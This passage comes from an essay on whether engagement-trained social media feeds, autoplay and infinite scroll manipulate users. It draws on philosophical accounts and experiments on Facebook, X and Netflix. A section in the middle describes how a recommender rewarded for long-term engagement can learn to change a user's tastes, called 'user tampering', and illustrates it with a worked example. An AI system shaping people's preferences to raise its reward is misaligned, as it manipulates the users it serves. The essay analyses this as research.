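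The good-faith defence is harder to make now than it was in 2010, when an engineer might reasonably have assumed that people click on what matters to them. To assume that now, she would have to ignore a good deal of evidence, at least about replies and political posts. Many platforms also survey their users and use predictions of the answers in their rankings, which suggests that they don't consider engagement enough. An engineer can still use clicks in good faith as evidence of what users value, but if she learned that anger inflates replies and kept the same formula, she would have to explain why. If her reason was that the formula held people's attention, Klenk's charge would apply to her after all.

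## Must a charge of manipulation show that feeds change beliefs or behaviour?

An engineer who chooses a ranking formula because she expects it to hold people's attention can meet Klenk's conditions even if the formula doesn't work. Suppose she gives replies a large weight, but the people who get her feed don't stay longer, reply more or think differently than people who see the newest posts first. On Klenk's account she has still acted manipulatively, because she chose the formula for its expected effect and not to show anyone reasons.

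This affects what researchers should look at. Klenk complained in 2020 that most work concentrated on users. He thinks researchers should study the "supply-side", meaning what the software and its makers aim at, to find out whether a feed is manipulative. He doesn't dismiss research on users, but on his view it answers a different question.

On other accounts, a feed manipulates users only if it affects them. Noggle now holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, so on his view a feed that induces none hasn't manipulated anyone. Pepp and her colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of influence, so on their view a post that leaves its viewer unchanged hasn't manipulated her. Ordinary speech supports both sides. We would call a salesman manipulative even if his customer saw through him and left, but we wouldn't say that he had manipulated her.

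Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the claim that a feed is manipulative from the claim that it manipulated a particular user into staying. The first can be true because of the feed's ranking formula alone, but the second needs evidence about the user. Critics who want feeds changed usually care about the second claim as well. So does Klenk, up to a point, since he thinks that manipulation, like paternalism, may please people now and leave them worse at making decisions later. Whether feeds have such effects is an empirical question.

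### Risk in place of proof

Graff takes a position in between. On his autonomy risk view, online influence is *pro tanto* wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He leaves open whether to call such influence manipulation and classes it as a form of negligence. If a landlord exposes tenants to asbestos, we can blame him without knowing whether a particular tenant will get cancer or, if she does, whether the asbestos caused it.

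Graff follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in taking autonomy to mean being at least part author of one's own life. He sets two conditions. First, a person must be able to act, often enough, for motivating reasons that are also normative reasons. The man who left his umbrella at home because of a clear sky fell short of this in a small way. Second, her decisions must fit her broader commitments and plans. A person usually has good reasons to spend an evening in any of several ways, and if moods or other people always settle which one she chooses, her life isn't really of her own making.

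Feeds threaten the first condition when they present something that isn't a reason as if it were, as a false flood rumour does, or play on an irrational fear. Heavy use may also weaken the attention and memory that people need to find out what reasons they have. Graff worries mainly about the training, in which the system learns in great detail what moves a particular person but not whether it gives her a reason. Moderators can take down the rumour, but they can't stop a harmless advertisement from reaching Alice when her mood will lead her to act on it unwisely. To do that, they would have to know each user's weaknesses, which is impractical and would invade users' privacy.

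The second condition can fail even when the feed gives Alice a good reason. Suppose she has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. The concert is a reason to go out, but it weighs so heavily with her only because the photos have made her feel insecure, or because the advertisement reached her when she already felt insecure. Graff calls the first inducing a motivational state and the second exploiting one. One evening at a concert hardly matters, but if this keeps happening, she may give up French and eventually stop thinking of herself as curious about languages.

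Sharely has no information that its user is learning French, and Graff doesn't think it needs any. A friend who brings up famine relief knows which cause he thinks deserves the money, and can hold back if the other person has already committed her donations elsewhere. A system that exploits every mood it detects, whenever this raises the training metric, will predictably interfere with many people's plans.

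Nys and Engelen object that views like this assume people would have acted autonomously without the feed, when often they wouldn't have. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so he needs to show only that feeds make people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

The claim that algorithmic curation puts users' autonomy at risk is still a claim about effects. We can say that asbestos puts a tenant at risk, without tracing a single case of cancer to it, only because researchers found more cancer among exposed people than among others. Graff accepts that his comparison fails unless people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy without algorithmic curation than with it, and he offers his examples as illustrations, not as proof that the risks materialize. His view therefore requires evidence about people like Alice, though not proof that Alice herself was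 affected.

### Switching the ranking off

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics ran them with the platforms' owner, Meta. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design on legal, privacy or practical grounds but couldn't censor the findings. One hypothesis was that a chronological feed would reduce polarization, as Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains.

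*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual algorithmic feed. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The switch had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

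A companion experiment with a pool of 23,000 Facebook users removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news and clicked less, but Princeton's public affairs school reports no change in their polarization or attitudes either (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) disputes what the chronological-feed experiment shows. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group was therefore using an unusually cautious feed, and Guess and colleagues hadn't reported this. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported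 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

We can't subtract one figure from the other, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy content by links to outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues measured it by posts from users with two or more reports against them. A surge in false stories about the election may also have hidden part of the fall. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that anyone's attitudes would have changed if Meta had left the ranking alone. But the null result came from comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily altered, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary ranking than it first seemed.

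The percentages matter less to Klenk's charge than the claim by some Facebook employees that the company withdrew the emergency measures in the interest of growth. If the employees are right, the measures fail Klenk's relaxed test, because Facebook dropped them when they conflicted with engagement.

### Switching it on

Removing a ranked feed doesn't undo all the effects of introducing one. Suppose the feed shows a user a political activist's posts, and she follows him. If she then switches to a chronological feed, his posts are still in it because she follows him.

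Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching users to a ranked feed and of switching them away from it, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

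People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their politics moved to the right. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

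The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Those who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed would then have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had stayed on the chronological setting. So the null result on Facebook and Instagram may mean that ranking had no political effect there, or that it had already had one that the chronological feed couldn't undo.

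People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may differ from others, perhaps in wanting more control, and Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out that this explains part of the asymmetry. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents. It was measured only on X, during one summer, and X has since replaced the ranker. One of the researchers, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that the effects are small by conventional standards but emerged after only seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years. The total effect would be larger if the effects accumulate, but a seven-week experiment can't establish that they do.

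### Changing what the ranking favours

Two other teams kept a ranked feed but changed what it ranked highly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers' software moved them up or down the feed. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, and the reranking changed their ratings by about 2 points.

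Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their browser extension gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. A common measure of affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Across the five alternatives combined, this gap shrank by 1.5 points on the same scale. On the researchers' broader index, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That is tiny, though they point out that the warmth gap in the US has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. They found no effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

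| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | Facebook and Instagram users, three months, 2020 | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to ranked | 1,206 X users, seven weeks, 2023 | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; polarization unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Ranked to chronological | 3,759 X users, seven weeks, 2023 | No detectable change |
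| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile partisan posts moved | 1,256 X users, ten days, 2024 | Warmth towards the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 users of three platforms, up to six months, 2024–25 | Polarization down 1.5 points out of 100 |

These experiments show that ranking can change political attitudes a little, but not that it does so by manipulation, because people can change their minds for good reasons. Someone who came to care more about inflation after seven weeks on X may have learned something about inflation. One reason to suspect manipulation is that Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations were 58% less likely to appear in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more likely. But the researchers didn't measure how good people's reasons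 were for their new views.

An engagement-trained feed is built to get people to stay, click or reply. If it also changes someone's views on Ukraine, that is a side effect, unless someone tuned the ranking to cause it. The evidence does show an effect on how long people stay. People who left the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram spent substantially less time on those platforms, and people who joined X's ranked feed used X more.

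Engagement-optimized feeds keep people longer, which already meets the demand for proof that they change behaviour. But a feed that showed people what they had reason to see might also keep them longer. On an account like Noggle's or Pepp's, the extra time would support the charge of manipulation only if people spent it against their own better judgement.

### Compulsive use and well-being

The best evidence that people use apps more than they want to comes from the experiment on app limits, in which people who could restrict their own use chose to, and used the apps 16% less. The result also fits Graff's second condition, because a limit is a plan, and the people who set one evidently expected that they wouldn't keep to it without help. But the limits applied to whole apps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the unwanted time was due to ranking and how much to notifications, habit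 or messages from friends.

Evidence on mental health is more mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's ranking on or off had no significant effect on subjective well-being, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the ranking on three platforms. Stray and colleagues also cite a study without random assignment, in which Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives and found that well-being was lower in the short term when they used Twitter. This could be an effect of Twitter, or people could be opening it when they already feel bad.

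Graff relies partly on a 2014 study that found that Facebook users mostly compare themselves with people who seem more popular or successful, and that this lowers their self-esteem. He adds that later findings on self-esteem are inconclusive, possibly because the effect varies a great deal between people.

The feed experiments are a particularly poor guide to how feeds affect adolescents. Stray and colleagues recruited adults, and the average age in the X experiment was about fifty. A feed that leaves the average fifty-year-old's life satisfaction unchanged might still harm a fourteen-year-old. Facebook could reportedly tell when teenagers felt insecure, but that doesn't establish that the feed made them feel that way. Average effects also can't show whether a platform harmed one particular teenager, which a jury may have to decide.

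### When changing people pays

Most feed experiments test whether a feed happens to change people. Changing people could also increase the engagement that the feed is optimized for. This is a particular concern with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, often over a long period.

Suppose a user is slightly more interested in explainers than in outrage clips. On each visit, an explainer has a 0.5 chance of engaging her and a clip a 0.4 chance. But after three clips she acquires a taste for them, and from then on a clip has a 0.9 chance. A ranker that considers only the current visit will always show her the explainer. A ranker rewarded for its total over ten visits can compare two plans:

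Explainers throughout: 10 × 0.5 = 5

Clips throughout: 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5

The system will show the clips. They engage her less than the alternative for the first three visits, but she is easier to engage afterwards. Over T visits, the clips produce more total engagement when 1.2 + 0.9(T − 3) > 0.5T, which is true from the fourth visit on. Nobody has to program the system to change her tastes. Rewarding it over a long enough period is sufficient, provided that it can learn how her tastes respond to what it shows her.

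Carroll and colleagues describe this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call such behaviour "user tampering". Rewarding the system only for the current visit is not a complete remedy, because Carroll and colleagues point out that short-sighted systems can also cause unwanted shifts. If a clip had a 0.55 chance of engaging the user from the start, the short-sighted ranker would show her clips on every visit, and her tastes would change in the same way.

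Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether the difference between these two rankers matters. The ranker that plans over ten visits shows the clips partly because they tend to change the user's tastes, which is the kind of explanation Pepp and her colleagues look for. For the short-sighted ranker, the change is a by-product. Klenk would call both manipulative, since neither chose the clips in order to show the user a reason to watch them. Graff would find the same risk in both, as long as the company could have foreseen it.

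Changes in taste aren't always bad, however. A series of explainers might be dull for three episodes and still leave the user with a lasting interest in the subject. A ranker that optimizes for long-term engagement could have an incentive to show it to her, while one that optimizes for immediate engagement would drop it after the first episode. Designers therefore have to decide which shifts are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues suggest using past data to model how users' preferences change, estimating from that model how a new ranker would affect those preferences, and defining a range of policies that the designers believe to be safe. Recommenders optimized to stay within this range avoided manipulative strategies, such as making users more predictable, and still generated engagement.

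Simulated users change their tastes according to a model, so a simulation can show that a ranker would gain by changing people, but not that a deployed feed does so. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, because they found that a live feed changed whom people followed, but they didn't test whether the ranker chose its posts because of that change. Showing that would take evidence that a deployed system gives up engagement now to get more from the same people later, and none of the feed experiments looked for it. X's published score adds up predictions of how the viewer will react to the post in front of her, which makes it look more like the short-sighted ranker.

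### What small effects do to the charge

A null result doesn't count against Klenk's claim that engagement-trained feeds are manipulative, since that depends on how the system chooses posts. But it makes the claim less important, because a feed that hardly changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour could well be one of the trivial cases of manipulation he allows for.

On accounts that require an effect, the charge is stronger for time spent on feeds than for political views. There is fairly good evidence that feeds keep people on apps longer, and the app limits suggest that people regret some of that time. Someone who accepts Noggle's Mistake Account therefore has a reasonable case that feeds help to induce akrasia, though we don't yet know how much of it is due to ranking. The shift in political views on X was real but small, and nobody has shown that it involved mistakes.

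For Graff, much depends on how an average effect is distributed. An average of 0.027 standard deviations, like the one Stray and colleagues found, could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 27 people in every thousand moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move. Asbestos is closer to the second pattern, since it kills some of the people exposed to it and leaves many unharmed. Detecting that pattern takes very large samples, and Gauthier and colleagues say that theirs was too small to test reliably for differences between groups.

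A platform could fairly complain that, on this reasoning, no null result would ever clear it. Graff needs to say what evidence would count against his view. Political attitudes are the wrong thing to measure, because someone can change her vote autonomously, or waste every evening on a feed and still vote the same way. A better experiment would ask people at the start what they hope to do with their free time, assign them at random to an engagement-trained feed, a chronological one or none, and check some months later who had kept to their plans. If the people with the engagement-trained feed had done so as well as everyone else, Graff would have to give up a good part of his second argument.

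## Does the manipulation lie in the ranking model or in autoplay and infinite scroll?

A chronological feed with no last page can also use up someone's evening. The ranking model selects which post comes next, but other parts of the product, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, affect whether the user looks at another post at all. The difference matters because a company or a regulator can change one part without changing the other.

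Researchers who study interface design don't always separate the ranking model from features like autoplay and infinite scroll. Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Dark Patterns That Steal Our Attention*, define an attention-capture dark pattern as a design or function that exploits psychological vulnerabilities to maximize time, visits or interactions "against the person's will". They recorded their own use of Facebook and YouTube for a week and found five such patterns, including recommendations, autoplay, infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh.

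### What each feature does to a decision

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes Netflix's version, in which a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach and the episode begins after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. The trade site Telecompetitor quotes an earlier Netflix announcement in which the countdown lasted 15 seconds. Autoplay replaces the viewer's decision to continue with a decision to stop, which she has very little time to make.

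Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so she never reaches it. Researchers call the end of a page or an episode a stopping cue, meaning that it prompts people to think about doing something else. A user with infinite scroll can stop after any post, but nothing prompts her to, so she tends to put the decision off. Monge Roffarello and De Russis add that she can't predict how good the next post will be, which gives her a reason to keep looking.

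Pull-to-refresh lets a user swipe down to check for new posts. The user still decides whether to check, but the swipe sometimes brings something new and sometimes nothing. Monge Roffarello and De Russis compare this to a slot machine.

Notifications affect an earlier decision, whether to open the app. They let the company choose the moment, instead of leaving the user to open the app when she thinks of it. Netflix, for example, tested push messages, such as a reminder that a show had come out, on about 2,000 members for roughly a week. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), which reanalyses the test, treats it as known that such messages strongly increase engagement.

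Hard-to-find exits hinder a user who has already decided to leave. Researchers who study dark patterns call such confusing menus "labyrinthine navigation", which *A Necessary Evil* (2026) lists among the strategies that shape people's decisions within a service. Netflix's autoplay switch is a mild example. Viewers have been able to turn autoplay off since 2020, but only in the account settings on the website, and 92% of the people in the autoplay experiment usually watched on a smart TV.

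### One design for everybody

A feature such as infinite scroll is usually the same for all users. It works on a weakness that most people share and needs no record of what a particular user has done. A ranking model selects content separately for each person, which is why Graff worries that it will learn to reach Alice when she is feeling insecure.

In real products, the ranking model and the interface can be hard to separate. A company can time notifications to suit each user's habits. YouTube's autoplay starts a video the recommender picked, without waiting for the viewer to agree to it. Netflix's autoplay usually plays the next episode of the same series, so it doesn't need a model to choose.

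On Klenk's account, the editor who follows her traffic dashboard is manipulative even though she shows every reader the same page, so a feature can be manipulative even if it works the same way for every user. We can see which parts of a feed the charge applies to by changing one part at a time.

Suppose the invented feed keeps its engagement formula but shows ten posts at a time, with a "show more" button at the bottom. The outrage clip still comes first because it scores 1.90. The break gives the user a chance to remember the river or decide to go to bed, but it doesn't change why each post is ranked where it is. On Klenk's view, the order is as manipulative as before.

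Suppose the feed shows the newest posts first but never ends. If the company removed the end of the page to keep her scrolling, it meets both of Klenk's conditions, like the company that chose newest-first order to make people check the app. It manipulates her into scrolling further, but not into seeing any particular post. If engineers adopted infinite scroll because users with poor eyesight couldn't hit the "next page" link, the first condition isn't met and nobody has manipulated her.

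| | Page breaks | Infinite scroll, kept to prolong sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement ranking** | The order is manipulative | The order and the missing end are both manipulative |
| **Newest first** | Neither is manipulative | The missing end is manipulative, but the order isn't |

### Keeping whatever wins the test

Companies often choose features by A/B testing, in which they show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the one that does better on some measure. Tubefilter's *Netflix Increased Watch Time 20% By Testing Title Images With Subscribers* (2016) describes how Netflix did this with the pictures that advertise its titles. Staff tried about six images for a title on a small group of subscribers, then gave everyone the image that drew the most interaction. Watch time rose by 20 to 30% on titles with tested images.

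A company can select a feature by the same procedure. Suppose a streaming company tests a 15-second autoplay countdown against a 5-second one, and keeps the shorter because people watch more hours with it. The effect on viewing then explains why the company uses the shorter countdown, just as the predicted replies explain why the outrage clip comes first. A ranking model repeats the selection for every user and every post, while the A/B test makes it once for everybody, but in both cases the company chooses whatever produces the target behaviour. Klenk's website owner, whose software installs the best-selling version of a page, selects designs this way.

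Outsiders cannot easily tell how often platforms choose features based on time spent alone. The business site Startuppedia repeats an online comment by someone who claims to have built Netflix's autoplay and says it raised hours watched more than any other feature the company tested. The comment is unverified and deserves little weight, but this kind of evidence would matter because it concerns why the company kept the feature.

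A defender of platforms could object that features like infinite scroll and autoplay have no content. An outrage clip may inform or mislead the user, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone considered her reasons for watching it. Infinite scroll doesn't tell her anything, and if it has no reasons to reveal, its designers aren't at fault for being indifferent to whether it reveals any. A shop that widens its door because that brings in more people has also chosen a design for its effect, and few people would call the door manipulative.

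Klenk's account, however, also covers influences that have no content, such as the smell of cookies at a house viewing. His example of subscriptions that are hard to cancel, a design whose function is to lock customers in, is closer to autoplay and infinite scroll. Klenk doesn't apply his second condition to this example, but the result is fairly clear, because companies don't hide a cancel button to show customers why they should stay. A company that wanted to do that could list the subscription's benefits on the cancellation page.

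So even when a feature has no content, the company could have chosen a design that prompted customers to consider their reasons. The same goes for autoplay. At the end of an episode, a service could show the time and ask whether the viewer wants another. A five-second countdown instead replaces the pause in which she might have noticed that it was midnight.

This reply doesn't cover the shop door, which leaves shoppers as much time to think as they had before. A better answer is that a wide door mostly helps people do what they have already decided to do. Platforms make the same claim for autoplay, and it is a reasonable one, since someone who has settled down to watch three episodes gains nothing from pressing a button twice. The test is whether the company would keep the feature if it were just as convenient but people watched less. Most viewers can't reach the autoplay switch from their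 television, which suggests that convenience isn't the only motive, though neglect could also explain it.

The subscription case also has a weakness. A customer who gives up at the sixth menu still knows why she wants to cancel. The company has made it harder for her to act on her reasons, which looks more like obstruction than manipulation. "Manipulation" fits better if she can't find the button and concludes that she has to wait until the end of the year.

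For philosophers who think manipulation requires intention, features such as autoplay are easier to call manipulative than rankings are. Somebody decided to build autoplay, whereas no engineer picked a particular outrage clip for a particular user. Nys and Engelen note that a pub owner may not have thought much about where he puts the lager and the cider, but companies design online environments for a purpose. They add that manipulators typically hide what they are doing. The ranking formula fits that description better than autoplay, which runs in full view with a countdown on the screen.

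### What happens when people lose the feature

The clearest evidence on autoplay comes from the Netflix experiment. In the summer of 2023, researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and randomly told half of them to turn autoplay off. A browser extension checked the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who could compare each person's viewing during the experiment with their previous six months.

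After adjusting for the change in the other group, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. Those without autoplay also went 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change detectably, which suggests that autoplay lengthens sessions but doesn't make people start the next one sooner.

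Both groups watched more during the study than before it, probably because they knew researchers were interested, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and the records don't show whether they were awake, so some of the 21 minutes may have played while they slept. With 38 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

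The surveys make it harder to interpret the result as manipulation in Noggle's or Pepp's sense, which requires more than an increase in viewing time. Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had lost autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant in this group said that reaching for the remote made them aware of how many episodes they had watched. Autoplay had removed a chance for that viewer to reflect, but it had mainly saved effort for someone who missed it because the remote was out of reach.

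In a laboratory study, *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) gave 30 students a made-up social media app with the same 30 posts in the same order. Half could scroll freely, and the others had to react to each post or press "not interested" before they could see the next. The students who scrolled freely took 3.33 minutes on average to get through the posts, and the others took 8.67.

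In a later memory test, they were much better at telling posts they had seen from new ones, scoring 2.89 against 1.20, where zero means guessing. More time per post may explain part of the difference. But 53% of them found the app frustrating, and only 20% wanted more apps to work that way.

Because the posts and their order were identical, this experiment separates the feature's effect from the ranking's. It doesn't show that friction makes people leave earlier, since everyone had the same number of posts to get through. A company measured on engagement might have its own motives for adding this sort of friction, because the extra step lengthened the visit and would give the platform a reaction to every post as training data.

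Interrupting people while they scroll is less reliable than it sounds. In *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026), 104 people installed an Android app that interrupted them after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. The app showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually made the screen harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The pop-up got people to stop soonest, particularly impulsive people, but those who ignored it at first soon came to rate it badly. The study compared the interruptions only with one another, over seven days, so it doesn't show how long people would have scrolled without any.

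*Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier field study, found that context also mattered. For instance, sleepy users resented interruptions less.

### Separating the feature from the ranking

Several other studies changed more than one feature at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused* reports on 29 people who used a browser extension that let them replace infinite scroll with a "show more" button, turn off autoplay, and remove the sidebars on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and YouTube. They felt distracted 28% of the time in the week before using the extension and 7% with it. There was no comparison group, and people who knew what the tool was for may have expected to feel more focused. The drop also doesn't show which of the changes helped.

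*SwitchTube* (2026) describes an experimental YouTube app whose Focus version has no autoplay or related videos and hides home-page recommendations unless the user turns them on. In a field trial with 46 Americans, this version gave people a greater sense of control but didn't reduce the time they spent in the app. Because it changes both autoplay and recommendations, the trial couldn't separate their effects.

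*I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* (2020) also doesn't separate the effects of ranking and infinite scroll. Removing Facebook's newsfeed, which has both, cut daily scrolling by 73% in a group of about fifteen people. Another small group kept the newsfeed and got reminders of what they had come to Facebook to do. Their scrolling fell by 42%, although the ranking and infinite scroll were unchanged.

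Ranking also has an effect when the interface stays the same. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a study on a video platform built for research. The study changed only the rule for recommending videos on the page where people watch, and kept the interface, the stock of videos and the home feed constant. A rule based on similarity produced longer sessions. Ranking by similarity differs from ranking by predicted engagement, but the Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020 had a similar result. People whose feeds became chronological spent less time on the otherwise unchanged apps.

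Interface features can interfere with measuring recommendations. For part of its analysis of a Netflix experiment, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) counts only the first thing people play in each session, to exclude what they watch just by continuing.

Both parts can lengthen a visit, but none of these experiments shows how much each contributes during ordinary use of a real feed. Measuring that would take an experiment with four groups, one for each combination in the table above. Anyone who holds that manipulation requires an effect needs that experiment before blaming one part in particular, but Klenk doesn't, because he can judge each part by why it is there.

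Even then, the blame may not divide neatly between the ranking model and infinite scroll. Suppose a user has a fixed chance of stopping after each post. If that chance is 0.2, she sees 1/0.2 = 5 posts on average. Suppose also that engagement ranking and infinite scroll each halve the chance.

| | Page breaks | Infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
| **Newest first** | 0.20 chance of stopping, 5 posts | 0.10 chance, 10 posts |
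| **Engagement ranking** | 0.10 chance, 10 posts | 0.05 chance, 20 posts |

She looks at twenty posts with the full product, and removing either the ranking or infinite scroll cuts that to ten. If we blamed each feature for the ten posts that disappear without it, we would blame the two together for all twenty, even though she would have looked at five with neither.

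## Who manipulates when a feed amplifies what other people made?

A company chooses its ranking formula and its infinite scroll, so it can't blame outsiders for either. But it usually doesn't write the posts. The neighbour wrote the flood warning and a stranger edited the outrage clip, so a company accused of manipulating the user can try to blame them.

Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican whose Twitter feed leaves her resentful. In a footnote, he asks whether the algorithm alone manipulates her or whether the people whose posts she reads do too. His definition suggests an answer because it concerns someone who uses a particular method to get a particular behaviour from a particular target. A creator and a platform usually want different things from the same viewer and use different methods to get them, so one post can be part of two influences that we can judge separately.

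### Four combinations of creator and ranker

The neighbour wants the user to move her car, and he posts the warning because it tells her why she should, so he manipulates nobody. The platform wants her to keep looking and replying, and its formula ranks the warning third because of the warning's score. The platform therefore meets both of Klenk's conditions towards her. The neighbour's sincerity doesn't excuse the platform, because the formula doesn't take sincerity into account.

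The stranger edited the outrage clip to make viewers angry enough to share it, and didn't care whether the full recording justified their anger. He may not have wanted anyone to believe anything false. Klenk remarks that fraudsters rarely deceive for the sake of deceiving, because they want money. Similarly, the stranger may only want followers. He acts manipulatively towards the people he made the clip for, and the platform does so towards each user it shows the clip to.

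So the answer to Klenk's question about Marianne is "in addition". If the radicals she follows closed their accounts, the formula would show her the next-highest-scoring post for the same reason as before. If Twitter switched to showing the newest posts first, the radicals would still be trying to provoke her.

Creators can also exploit the ranker. Anyone who reads X's published weights can see that a predicted reply counts for more than a like, and can end every post with "Am I wrong?" to draw replies. Klenk distinguishes technology that someone uses to manipulate from technology that itself manipulates. He also suggests that software makers may manipulate through their software, so there could be several layers of manipulation. In this example, the company uses the ranker to get replies from the creator's readers, and the creator uses it to get more readers.

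The third combination pairs a manipulative creator with a ranker designed to show people what they have reason to know. A candidate for the town council posts accurate photographs of a crack in the flood wall. He would have posted a smear if that would have won him more votes, so like Gorin's politician he is manipulative towards the voters. The platform isn't manipulative, because its ranker promotes the photographs on the grounds that the wall protects the user's street. Even if the photographs were fake, being fooled by them wouldn't make the platform manipulative.

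In the fourth case, a woman runs a page about the history of the river. Her photographs of old bridges get a few likes and her photographs of drowned cattle get hundreds, so she posts more cattle. Like the people Klenk mentions who pick the cruder image because attention rewards it, she may manipulate others unwittingly. The attention explains her choice, rather than anything the pictures show her readers, so she meets both conditions towards her readers. The platform does too.

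The company may also be manipulating the person who posts. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, the former Facebook president, on the likes and comments people receive: "that's going to get you to contribute more content". If the company shows her the likes in order to keep her posting, it is manipulating her into posting. It isn't manipulating her into posting about drowned cattle in particular, unless someone at the company wanted that or the feature exists to produce such posts.

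She might object that everyone on the platform competes for attention and knows the rules. Klenk accepts a similar defence for chess. A player who makes misleading moves to draw his opponent's pieces to the wrong side of the board isn't manipulating him, because no rule requires the player to care about his opponent's reasons. Rival creators may be in that position, but her readers came to read about the river and aren't competing with her.

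But she can follow the ranker's signals without being indifferent to her readers' reasons. If she notices that posts with dates in the captions do better, and adds dates because they help readers understand the pictures, she is doing what the editor did in using her dashboard to fix an unclear headline.

### Sharing a story to show which side one is on

Klenk's other example of ordinary users is people who share fake news. He thinks this often resembles manipulation more than deception, because the person sharing may not be trying to make anyone believe the story. Following Bergamaschi Ganapini, he suggests that sharing often signals that someone belongs to a group. When it does, the person chooses a story to communicate membership rather than to reveal reasons.

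The example fits Klenk's definition less neatly than he suggests. If a man wants his friends to think he is one of them, posting a story that only their side would post gives them fairly good evidence that he is, so his method reveals a reason for the belief he wants them to have. He doesn't care whether they believe the story itself, so the first condition isn't met for that belief. Klenk's verdict is easier to defend if the man wants his friends' approval and would post whatever got the most of it.

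The ranker then changes who reads the story. Forty friends may understand it as a sign of loyalty. If they like and repost it, the model may predict that strangers will too, and some of the strangers will take it as news. The platform shows the story to these strangers because of their predicted reaction, though the man never aimed it at them.

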